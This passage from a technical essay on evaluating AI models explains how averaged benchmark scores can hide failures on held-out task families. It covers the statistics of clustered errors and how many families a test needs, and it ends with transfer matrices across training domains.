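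The four scores in the example also have sampling error. With 500 items in each test and independent errors, the 95% interval for D extends almost 9 points either side of 12. Using the same items before and after usually narrows this interval.

A gain can also come from extra training, whatever its content. Qwen3-8B improved by 7.8 points on the untrained mysteries after training on ordinary data alone, so comparing scores before and after training would have put the duplicates' effect at 17.7 points instead of 9.9. The Sudoku developer can guard against this by training a second copy of the starting model for just as long on data without puzzles.

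Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if they do the training step themselves, for example through a company's fine-tuning service. Comparing two public releases is not enough, because the company may have changed many things between them and may have added zebra puzzles to the training data.

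## How a single average hides failures

A developer who has frozen a split by task family and checked the training data still has to decide how to report the scores. A single average over all the test items is the shortest report, but it can rise while the model gets worse at the tasks the claim is about.

### The weights are part of the claim

If a share w(g) of the test items belongs to group g, and the model's accuracy on that group is A(g), the overall score is

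A = Σ w(g) × A(g),

where the shares add up to 1. Suppose the Sudoku developer's test has 900 puzzles from trained families and 100 from held-out ones, with these invented results:

| Group | Share of items | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained families | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Held-out families | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All items | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |

After training, the model solves 135 more puzzles from the trained families and 10 fewer from the held-out families, so the average rises by 12.5 points. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell that the model now solves a third fewer puzzles from the held-out families.

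If the two groups had equal shares, the average would still rise, from 55% to 57.5%, and hide the loss on untrained families. Training adds 15 points on trained families and subtracts 10 on the others. If w is the share of puzzles from trained families, the average therefore changes by 15w − 10(1 − w) points, and it falls only when w is below 0.4.

Each of these averages is correct for some mix of puzzles. A user who brings nine familiar puzzles for every unfamiliar one can expect the model to solve 87.5% of them, and a user who brings equal numbers can expect 57.5%. The claim "solves kinds of logic puzzle absent from its post-training" gives the trained families a weight of zero, and by that measure the model's score fell from 30% to 20%. The weights are therefore part of the claim, and if a developer leaves them out, the meaning of the score depends on how many items are in each group.

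*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about language-model benchmarks in general. Taking a plain average is consistent with assuming that the prompts are a random sample from some real-world distribution of interest. Siska and colleagues hold that this assumption is generally false, because the distribution of interest depends on the use case. A plain average also gives a puzzle ten times the weight if the benchmark contains ten near-copies of it. Siska and colleagues found that a model's results on different prompts are correlated, partly because some prompts are close in meaning, and that accounting for these correlations can change how models rank on major benchmarks.

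The weights also have to be the same for each model being compared. Suppose the old model scored 80% on the first group and 30% on the second, in a test with equal shares of each, for an average of 55%. If the new model scores 78% and 28% on a revised test with the 90/10 mix, its average is 73%, even though it did worse on both groups.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested how much scores depend on the mix of questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. They divided each benchmark into subdomains by grouping questions on which a model's predictions were similar, then removed questions from the over-represented subdomains. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often by a statistically significant amount. Larger shifts are partly to be expected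 on benchmarks with uneven performance, because the researchers removed more questions from them. Still, the PubMedQA scores evidently depended on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contained.

An average can also make two different models look alike. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents a system for sorting benchmark questions by subject, skill and cultural setting. Among pairs of open models with similar totals, it reports a median difference of 1.24 points overall, but 4.70 points when compared by subject and 5.02 by skill. Some of the extra difference is sampling noise, since each category has fewer questions than the whole.

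### Accuracy on the line

Even if the developer reports the 100 held-out puzzles separately, the 20% score on them is still an average. The model might solve most of one held-out family and none of another. Research on image classifiers once offered some reassurance about such averages.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same data. They tested each on new items from the same source (in-distribution) and on items from a different source (out-of-distribution), then plotted one accuracy against the other. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line, so the models that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate out-of-distribution.

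The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't go above 100%, which would bend a trend near the top, so Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this probit scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Accuracy on the original ImageNet test then accounted for 99.6% of the variation in 219 models' accuracy on the rebuilt test. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

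The pattern had exceptions from the start. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues reported this as a case where accuracy on familiar data correlated only weakly with accuracy on new data.

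Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that on Camelyon17, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals (in-distribution, or ID) can go with lower accuracy on the new one (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They took ten networks that differed in their random seeds, retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data, and plotted each network separately. Almost every plot showed this inverse relation. They then used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features, which gave a wider range of models. Across these models, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell.

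A model can produce this pattern by relying on a feature that helps on familiar data but misleads elsewhere. If the training pictures show cows on grass and horses on sand, a classifier can improve its accuracy on similar pictures by using the background. The more it relies on the background, the less accurate it becomes on pictures where the backgrounds are swapped.

Teney and colleagues also explained how earlier studies could have missed such cases. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the inverse pattern disappeared, and the remaining models had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying out-of-distribution accuracy. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. They quote Miller and colleagues' suggestion that a strong correlation would let developers "focus on a single metric", but recommend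 tracking several. This gives the Sudoku developer another reason to choose checkpoints using separate validation families.

### Searching for the hidden subsets

The straight line could itself be a product of averaging. Take three invented models and 100 out-of-distribution images, of which 60 resemble the training data and 40 don't:

| Model | In-distribution | The 60 similar images | The 40 others | All 100 |
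|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 80% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Over all 100 images, the models rank in the same order as they do on in-distribution data, but on 40 of those images the order is reversed. In a real dataset, nobody has marked such images in advance. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method to search for them.

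The method starts with a table of results in which Z(i, j) is 1 if model i classifies image j correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A second set of variables marks the chosen images, with s(j) equal to 1 if image j is in the subset and 0 otherwise. For a subset of S images, model i has accuracy

a(i, s) = Σ Z(i, j) s(j) / S, summed over the images j.

OODSelect looks for the choice of images that gives

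the minimum of corr(a_ID, a(s)), subject to Σ s(j) = S,

where a_ID lists the models' in-distribution accuracies, a(s) lists their accuracies on the subset, and both are on the probit scale. In words, it seeks the S images on which being better in-distribution goes most strongly with being worse. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore let each s(j) take any value between 0 and 1, added a penalty λ(S − Σ s(j))² for straying from the chosen size, and improved the selection in small steps by gradient descent. They repeated this for many values of S.

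A stable estimate of the correlation requires many models. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, varying the architecture, pre-training and settings. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. The appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the correlation is negative in both cases but its strength is uncertain. For a subset of 50,000 images, the appendix gives −0.83, and for 60,000 the correlation is about zero.

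The selected X-rays had some medical features in common. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. About 39% of the selected X-rays showed no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set, so a different mix of normal and abnormal X-rays doesn't explain the reversal.

These correlations are easy to overinterpret. Jarvis's MIT article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That range matches the sizes of the largest negatively correlated subsets in the different datasets. But a correlation of −0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation between models, which leaves room for many exceptions, and it doesn't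 measure how much accuracy the better models lose on those subsets. A hospital choosing between two models would need to know how accurate each one is on the affected patients.

The search found very little on PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets. The researchers trained 2,804 models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on 3,929 sketches. The largest subset they counted as negatively correlated had 250 sketches, about 6%, and its correlation was only −0.30 (standard error 0.17). When they compared the models' ranks instead, which reduces the influence of outliers, the correlation on the same sketches was +0.35. Salaudeen and colleagues say that such a small or noisy selection may not be informative.

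### Would such a search always succeed?

A sceptic can object that anyone free to choose among 71,433 images will find some that fit almost any pattern. Even if every model's mistakes were random, some images would favour the weaker models by luck, and a subset of those images would have a negative correlation even though no shortcut caused it.

A pattern that appears by chance in one set of models should disappear in another. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore split the models at random, using 60% to select the images, 20% to choose the settings and 20% to calculate the correlations they report. The negative correlations persisted in the last group.

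They also tried simpler ways of choosing images. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so a smaller sample doesn't by itself reverse the relation. They also tested the images that the most models got wrong, to check whether OODSelect was just selecting difficult ones. The correlation was zero for the hardest 1,000 X-rays, probably because nearly every model failed on them. It was −0.44 for the hardest 7,500, so difficulty may account for part of the effect at that size, though the correlation for OODSelect's subset was −0.98. For the hardest 55,000, the correlation was 0.84, the same as for random images. The search also nearly failed on PACS, which is further evidence that it doesn't succeed everywhere.

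These controls rule out pure luck but not other explanations. Randomly splitting the models has the same weakness as randomly splitting the puzzles, because closely related models, such as 50-layer and 152-layer versions of one network, can end up on opposite sides of the split. When the researchers kept each family of architectures on one side, the negative correlation for chest X-rays weakened but remained.

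The images had no such division. OODSelect chose the 55,000 X-rays based on models' results on them, and the reported correlation is for the same X-rays, so it doesn't establish that new patients would include a similar group. To test that, someone would have to turn the selection into a rule, such as a list of diagnoses, and apply it to new images. The researchers used language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

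The cause is also uncertain, because the X-ray collections follow different annotation guidelines. If the fifth hospital labels borderline cases differently, models that have learned the other hospitals' convention well will score worse on those cases even if they don't rely on any shortcut. The comparison with the hardest images helps control for random labelling errors, but not for a consistent difference in labelling.

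The result may also apply only to models trained on the data in question. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without further training, accuracy on the familiar images had a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the selected ones (0.94 for chest X-rays). Both sets may have been unfamiliar to those models, or both may have been in their training data. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that the usual positive correlation "can be an artifact of aggregating heterogeneous OOD examples", which fits the evidence well.

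### Comparing ways to report the scores

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, comparing whole test sets instead of searching for subsets. They post-trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from one dataset. They tested the models on seven other datasets at several points during training.

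Accuracy on all the datasets tends to rise as a model gets better at the task, which would make any two of them look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted the accuracy on each dataset from the in-distribution accuracy and kept the residual, the amount by which the model did better or worse than predicted. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of datasets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the sign for the same pair could change from one model to another. A model that does better than predicted on one unfamiliar dataset may therefore do worse than predicted on another. The study covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

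Its results also let us compare reporting formats on real scores. The table gives scores for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI. Guessing would score 50%. The last three rows are calculated from the rows above them.

| Score | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (trained) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
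| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |
| Average of the seven new datasets, equal weights | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Worst new dataset | 49.7% | 60.7% |
| Gap between SNLI and that average | 32.2 points | 27.8 points |

OLMo 2 is ahead of OPT on all three summary measures, but OPT scores 16 points higher on SciTail, which comes from science questions. Readers can see this only in the full list of scores, which they can also weight to match their own use. OPT would have the higher average if more than about 38% of a user's cases resembled SciTail and the rest were spread evenly over the other six datasets.

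A full list of scores is harder to use when it covers 20 families and ten models. Each score is also based on fewer items than the overall score, and a developer can draw attention to whichever scores improved. Breakdowns of some kind are already common. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and recorded 363 cases with scores for subsets of the task and 91 without. But a breakdown by subject or difficulty won't reveal a failure to generalise if every row mixes trained and held-out families.

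One compromise is to group related tasks and report an average for each group. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes a benchmark that does this for each broad ability and reports no composite score, partly because its tasks use different measures, such as accuracy for multiple choice and word overlap for summaries. However, a group's average can still hide a failure in one task.

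Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that a list of subdomain scores doesn't by itself tell readers how well the average represents them. They propose publishing a second number, HARMONY, beside the average. Each subdomain gets a value

p(g) ∝ w(g) × exp(−[(A(g) − A) / b]²),

where b sets the scale and the values add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these values, −Σ p(g) log p(g), divided by the logarithm of the number of subdomains. It is near 1 when many subdomains of similar size score close to the average, and lower when a few large ones dominate. It can miss a gap, however. With two groups of equal size, both are always equally far from the average, so HARMONY is 1 even if one scores 95% and the other 20%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present it as a diagnostic of one aspect of a benchmark, and it can't replace the group scores.

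A model's score on its worst task family is a suitable measure for a claim that the model works on every kind of task in some range. Miller and colleagues used a satellite-image test that scores each model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In the table, OPT's worst score shows that it did no better than guessing on PAWS, which its average of 63.9% hides. The drawback is that the score depends on a single family, so if that family's answer key is faulty, improving on the other families won't raise the score. The worst score is also noisier than an average, and it tends to fall as the tester divides the tasks into more families.

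Reporting the gap between trained and held-out scores makes it easier to see where performance drops. In the puzzle example, the gap widens from 50 points to 75, a clear warning that the skill may not generalise. However, a model that scores 20% on both groups has no gap, and a developer could narrow the gap by making the model worse at trained families. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the groups, as it did for EmbedPlan, so readers need to see both scores as well, ideally from before and after training.

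Readers can check what a single average means if its weights are declared. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) first averages the measures within each benchmark and then averages the benchmarks, so that a benchmark with many measures doesn't count for more. It also gives each model's average rank. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 20 points. EngGPT2 leads the other Italian models on both measures, and its lead on the accuracy average is more than 15 points.

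Declaring the weights doesn't make the scores comparable. If the developer marks a Sudoku as right or wrong but gives a zebra puzzle credit for each correct house, a model that half-solves every puzzle gets 0% on Sudoku and 50% on zebra puzzles. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes how averaging scores from different scoring rules can make both the totals and the ranking of models depend on those rules. Even when the weights are declared, the average hides failures on tasks with small weights.

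A single average is still useful. A developer can release only one checkpoint and needs a way to rank the candidates. An average over 1,000 puzzles varies less by chance than one over 50, and choosing the average in advance prevents the developer from picking out whichever of 20 family scores look good. When the mix of tasks in use is known, an average weighted to match it is the score a user needs. For example, a puzzle site where nine in ten requests come from trained families would be right to prefer the model that scores 87.5%.

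A developer can keep these advantages by setting two conditions before the test. The declared average must rise, and accuracy on the held-out families must not fall by more than a stated amount. With a limit of 5 points, the model in the example would meet the first condition and fail the second.

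## How many families a claim needs

A developer who promises that accuracy on held-out puzzle families will not fall by more than 5 points needs a test that can detect a fall of that size. The precision of such a test depends mainly on how many families it contains. A generator can produce thousands of puzzles, but adding more from the same families does less to improve precision.

Suppose the Sudoku developer holds out only zebra puzzles, and the model solves 70% of 10,000. This is still just one observation of how the model does on an unfamiliar family, and it might solve 20% or 95% of the puzzles in the next family.

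### Two sources of error in the average

Suppose the developer draws F families at random from all those the claim covers and tests the model on n items from each. The model's accuracy varies between families with a standard deviation of τ. Within a family, the scores on single items have an average variance of σ². The variance of the test average is then

Var(average) = τ²/F + σ²/(Fn).

The first term comes from chance in the choice of families, and the second from chance in the choice of items. Adding items to each family shrinks only the second term.

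For items marked right or wrong, σ² equals μ(1 − μ) − τ², where μ is the average accuracy over all families. If the average is 50% and the between-family standard deviation is 25 points, then τ² is 0.0625 and σ² is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for several test sizes. The last column shows the standard error a developer would report by treating all the items as independent.

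| Families | Items in each | Total items | Standard error | If items were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 96 | 8.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 3.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 2.6 points | 1.0 points |

The first row has the same numbers of families and items as the *HarnessMinusMinus* test set. With 50 families of 50 items each, doubling the items per family only reduces the error from 3.64 to 3.59 points, and even unlimited items per family would leave it at 3.54. Spreading the same 2,500 items over 100 families reduces it to 2.6. With 50 families, 2,500 items give about as precise an average as 189 items that each come from a different family.

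The 25 points are an assumption, and the gap between the last two columns shrinks if families differ less. When Boglioni and colleagues tested OPT 30B on seven new datasets, for example, its scores had a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that standard deviation, the standard error would be 6.4 points for 12 families of 8 and 2.2 points for 50 families of 50.

A developer doesn't need to know τ in advance. If the families are the same size, the developer can average the item scores within each family, then divide the standard deviation of the F averages by √F. The resulting standard error includes both sources of error. With few families, the 95% interval should extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side, because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. For 12 families the multiplier is 2.20, so a score of 50% with a standard error of 8.5 points has a 95%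 interval of 31% to 69%.

The formula can also be turned round to plan a test. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the developer needs roughly

F = (1.96/e)² × (τ² + σ²/n)

families. With τ at 25 points and 10 items in each family, a margin of 10 points takes 32 families and a margin of 5 points takes 125. New families are expensive, since each needs a generator and a checker, so some extra items per family are still worth having. For a fixed budget, the best n is √(c × σ²/τ²), where c is the cost of a new family divided by the cost of one item. If a family costs as much as 100 items, that comes to about 17 items each.

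The developer could also narrow the claim to the 12 families in the test. The first term then disappears, because the claim no longer covers other families, and the standard error falls to 4.4 points.

### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists argued over this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised the usual statistics in language studies. Suppose that 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and recognise the nouns faster. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample from a larger population (a random effect) but treated the words as the only ones of interest (a fixed effect). This analysis could show that other people would also recognise these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but researchers reported the result as a finding about nouns and verbs in general. If a few of the chosen nouns happened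 to be easy, recruiting more people would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. Clark's proposed remedies were very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so they could miss real effects. According to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed such studies over the following two decades.

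In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extended the argument beyond words. He observes that psychologists routinely treat people as a random sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those too. He argues that this can greatly inflate the false positive rate and leads researchers to make sweeping claims that have little to do with the quantities they calculated. An AI developer makes the same mistake by testing 96 items from 12 families, calculating the standard error as if the items were independent, and then making a claim about "new kinds of puzzle".

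Brain-imaging research offers a close parallel to the table above. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would question a study comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many make the equivalent comparison with stimuli. Although the studies it analysed had relatively many participants, the standardised effects became much smaller when the analysis allowed for variation between stimuli, probably because there were few stimuli.

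### Clustered errors for model evaluations

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this way of thinking to language models. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions. When the questions come in related groups, or clusters, he recommends a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (s(i) − s̄)(s(j) − s̄)].

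Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel when scores within a cluster are unrelated, which leaves a value close to the ordinary standard error.

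Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The RACE-H results show that clustering isn't always a serious problem, but a developer has to do the calculation to find out. If the clusters are families with equal numbers of items, the formula gives almost the same answer as dividing the standard deviation of the family averages by √F. With 12 families, the formula's answer is about 4% smaller, which is another reason to use a wider interval when there are few families.

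*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that performs these calculations, and argues that the statistics already existed but evaluators lacked a standard, tested implementation. Users still have to decide what counts as a cluster. The paper itself attributes Miller's factor of three to repeated answers to the same question, but the factor came from different questions about the same passage. The Sudoku developer, whose claim is about new families, needs to cluster by family. Grouping five attempts at each zebra puzzle corrects for the repeats but still treats 50 zebra puzzles as independent evidence about new families.

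Repeated attempts have diminishing returns, for the same reason that extra items do. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller shows that answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it six times cuts it by five-ninths. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Comparing two models on the same families usually takes fewer families than estimating either score, because the same families tend to be hard for both models. Suppose each average has an error of 8.5 points. The error of the difference would be 12.0 points if the models were tested on different families, but 5.4 points if they were tested on the same families and their family scores had a correlation of 0.8.

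The developer's promise about a 5-point fall is a comparison of this kind, between the model before and after training. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference. With families in place of questions it becomes

F = 7.85 × (s/d)²,

where d is the size of the change and s is the standard deviation of the change across families. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If s is 15 points, detecting a change of 10 points takes about 18 families, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 71. With 12 families, the 95% interval would extend 9.5 points either side of the measured change, so a measured fall of 5 points could easily be chance.

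### When a model passes every family

Suppose the developer sets a pass mark for each family, and the model passes all of them. It might seem that the between-family variation has gone, but the test could have missed the families on which the model fails. If it would fail a share q of all families, the chance that it passes k families drawn at random is (1 − q)ᵏ. The largest q that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean sweep is

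q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

At 95% confidence, a model that passes all of 12 randomly chosen families could still fail up to 22% of the families the claim covers. If it passes all of 50, that limit falls to 6%. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 families without a failure. One failure raises the limit to 34% for 12 families and 9% for 50.

A model can pass the test for a family of puzzles even if it is unreliable on that family. If passing means solving all eight puzzles, a model that solves 80% of the puzzles in a family will pass about one time in six. The bound therefore applies to the share of families on which the model would fail a test like this one, which may be smaller than the share on which it is unreliable.

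A more serious problem is that developers seldom draw families at random. They use families that already have a generator, or whose answers a program can easily check. Bean and colleagues found this kind of convenience sampling in many benchmarks. If 20 families are split at random into training and test sets, the test families are a random sample of those 20 only, not of logic puzzles in general. The standard errors above have the same problem, because Miller's formula also assumes that the clusters are drawn independently from the population of interest.

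Near-duplicate families weaken the bound further. If four of the 12 families are variants of one puzzle, there are really only nine, and the bound rises from 22% to 28%.

A developer can make the assumption more credible by drawing the test families at random from a list that somebody else compiled, such as every puzzle type in a magazine's archive, before writing any generators. The bound then holds for the types on that list. Extending it to all logic puzzles requires an argument that the list is representative.

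### Estimating every family at once

Some claims are about each family separately. For example, someone running a puzzle site might want to know the model's accuracy on every kind of puzzle to within 5 points. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many test items such a claim needs. They consider m environments, each a distribution of items, and require all the estimates to be within ε of the truth simultaneously, with high probability.

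In the worst case, the number of items has to grow in proportion to m/ε². The proof uses families that have nothing in common. In each one, the model errs at a rate slightly above or below one half, and the direction in one family gives no information about the others. Finding each direction takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, like deciding which way a slightly biased coin leans, and the evaluator has to do this m times. Estimating only the worst family's score is no easier, because any of them might be the worst. For 50 families and a margin of 5 points, m/ε² is 20,000. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,520 items per family, or 76,000 in all, are enough for 95% confidence.

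Testing can take much less work when the environments overlap. Suppose 50 puzzle sites all offer the same Sudoku, Kakuro and zebra puzzles, in different proportions. The developer can test the model once, on a sample with equal numbers of each kind, and reweight the results for each of the 50 sites. For a site with 60% Sudoku, 30% Kakuro and 10% zebra puzzles, each Sudoku result counts 1.8 times, each Kakuro result 0.9 times and each zebra result 0.3 times. Each weight is the puzzle's share of the site divided by its share of the sample, which is one third.

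Wu and colleagues measure how well one sampling distribution q can cover an environment p with the χ² divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p(z) − q(z))² / q(z), summed over the items z.

Wu and colleagues choose q to make the largest divergence over all the environments as small as possible, and call that minimum V. On the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² items are then enough, where m is the number of environments and δ is the permitted chance of error. For the site above, the divergence from the equal mix is 0.38, and no site offering only these three kinds can exceed 2, so 1 + V is at most 3 however many sites there are. The number of items still grows with the logarithm of m, and Wu and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this. They also prove that the number of items must grow with V, but only under a condition on how the evaluator samples, so it remains open whether V is the right measure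 in every case.

A family-level test can't reduce the number of items in this way. If no puzzle belongs to two families, the best q is an equal mix of all of them, and 1 + V equals m. This is the worst case, where each family needs its own items. The theory also assumes that the evaluator knows all m environments and can draw items from them, so it gives the number of items needed to measure 50 known families but doesn't apply to a 51st.

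Claims of perfection are even harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider a system that answers correctly on every input except a hidden block. If there are about a billion possible inputs and the block is 1,001 consecutive inputs placed at random, an evaluator who tries 268,000 inputs will miss it about three-quarters of the time. The system can be a small logic circuit, so knowing that it is simple doesn't solve the problem. Knowing that any flaw must be widespread would help. For one class of functions they discuss, a wrong function errs on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests would reveal it. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits to hold for neural networks but have not proved it.

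### Noise in the lowest family score

A developer who claims that the model works on every family will probably report the lowest family score. With few items per family, this score tends to be lower than the model's true score on its worst family. The measured score for that family is right on average, but the developer will report a lower one whenever another family happens to score below it.

The bias can be large. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% on every family, so no family is worst. The lowest score would then average as follows.

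| Families | Items in each | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 22% |
| 12 | 50 | 38% |
| 50 | 50 | 34% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 47% |

A developer who saw 22% might spend weeks on a weakness that doesn't exist. The bias is smaller when families truly differ, because fewer of them are close enough to the bottom to score lowest by chance. It grows with the number of families, so a model tested on 50 families can look less reliable than an identical model tested on 12. The main remedy for this bias is adding items to each family, although that did little for the overall average.

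Another option is to find the lowest-scoring family on one set of items and then score that family again on new items. The second score is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on that family. It may still be higher than the true minimum across families, because the chosen family may have scored lowest on the first set only by chance.

Neither remedy accounts for the families outside the test. If the developer draws 12 families at random, there is a 28% chance that none is among the hardest tenth of the families the claim covers. The lowest score in the test can then be higher than the AI's true score on those hardest families, even if it is lower than its true score on every family tested.

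## Testing transfer from one domain to others

If the Sudoku developer wants to claim that practice at logic puzzles also makes the model better at mathematics, they have to hold out the whole domain of mathematics for testing. The result may depend on which domain is used for training and which for testing, so researchers often try all the pairs in one experiment.

### The transfer matrix

The researcher makes several copies of one starting model, post-trains each copy on a single domain, and tests every copy on all the domains. If A(i, j) is the accuracy on domain j of the copy trained on domain i, and A(0, j) is the starting model's accuracy on domain j, each cell of the matrix is

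G(i, j) = A(i, j) − A(0, j).

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and four domains. They trained each copy by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems. The puzzle data covered 36 kinds of puzzle, but the logic data covered only knights and knaves, in which every speaker either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver works out who is which. The table below shows the gains in percentage points. Its last two rows are calculated from the others.

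| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Puzzle test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 12.8 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 76.6 |
| Average gain from the other three domains | 21.1 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| The same, as a share of the gain from the test's own domain | 82% | 50% | 12% | 11% |

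The diagonal, from 25.7 at the top left to 76.6 at the bottom right, gives each copy's gain in its own domain. These gains support claims about learning within a domain, and sometimes only narrower claims. For example, logic training raised the logic score from 21% to 97.7%, but the training and test problems were all knights-and-knaves puzzles, so the result supports a claim only about new puzzles of that type.

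Each row gives the effects of one kind of training. The logic row supports the claim "Post-training this model on knights and knaves raises its score on this maths test by about 24 points." Averaging each row without its diagonal cell is not a fair way to rank how well the domains transfer, because each average leaves out a different test. The maths average is at a disadvantage because it leaves out the maths test, which improved most easily. A fairer method is to compare two kinds of training only on tests that are foreign to both. Puzzle training beat maths training on science (18.5 points to 9.0) and on logic (12.8 to 9.0).

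Each column shows how much each kind of training raised the score on one test. Training on logic, science or puzzles raised the maths score by 18 to 24 points, most of the gain from maths training. Science and puzzles helped almost as much as logic, which makes it less likely that logic teaches something mathematics needs, as a developer might have concluded from the logic row alone. On the logic test, by contrast, only logic training took the model above 33%.

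The starting scores also need checking. Yang and colleagues measured each run's gain from its score at the first training step. On the maths test, those starting scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, although every run began from the same model. If the gains are measured from the average starting score instead, the gain from logic training falls from 24.2 to 20.9 points and the gain from science training rises from 20.8 to 22.9, making science training's gain the larger of the two.

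On the science test, GPQA, the starting scores were between 8% and 11%. GPQA's questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model scores below that if it often fails to give an answer the scorer can read. The score was still only 19.6% after training on maths and 21.5% after training on logic. Both gains could come entirely from presenting answers properly, with no improvement in science.

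### Six domains

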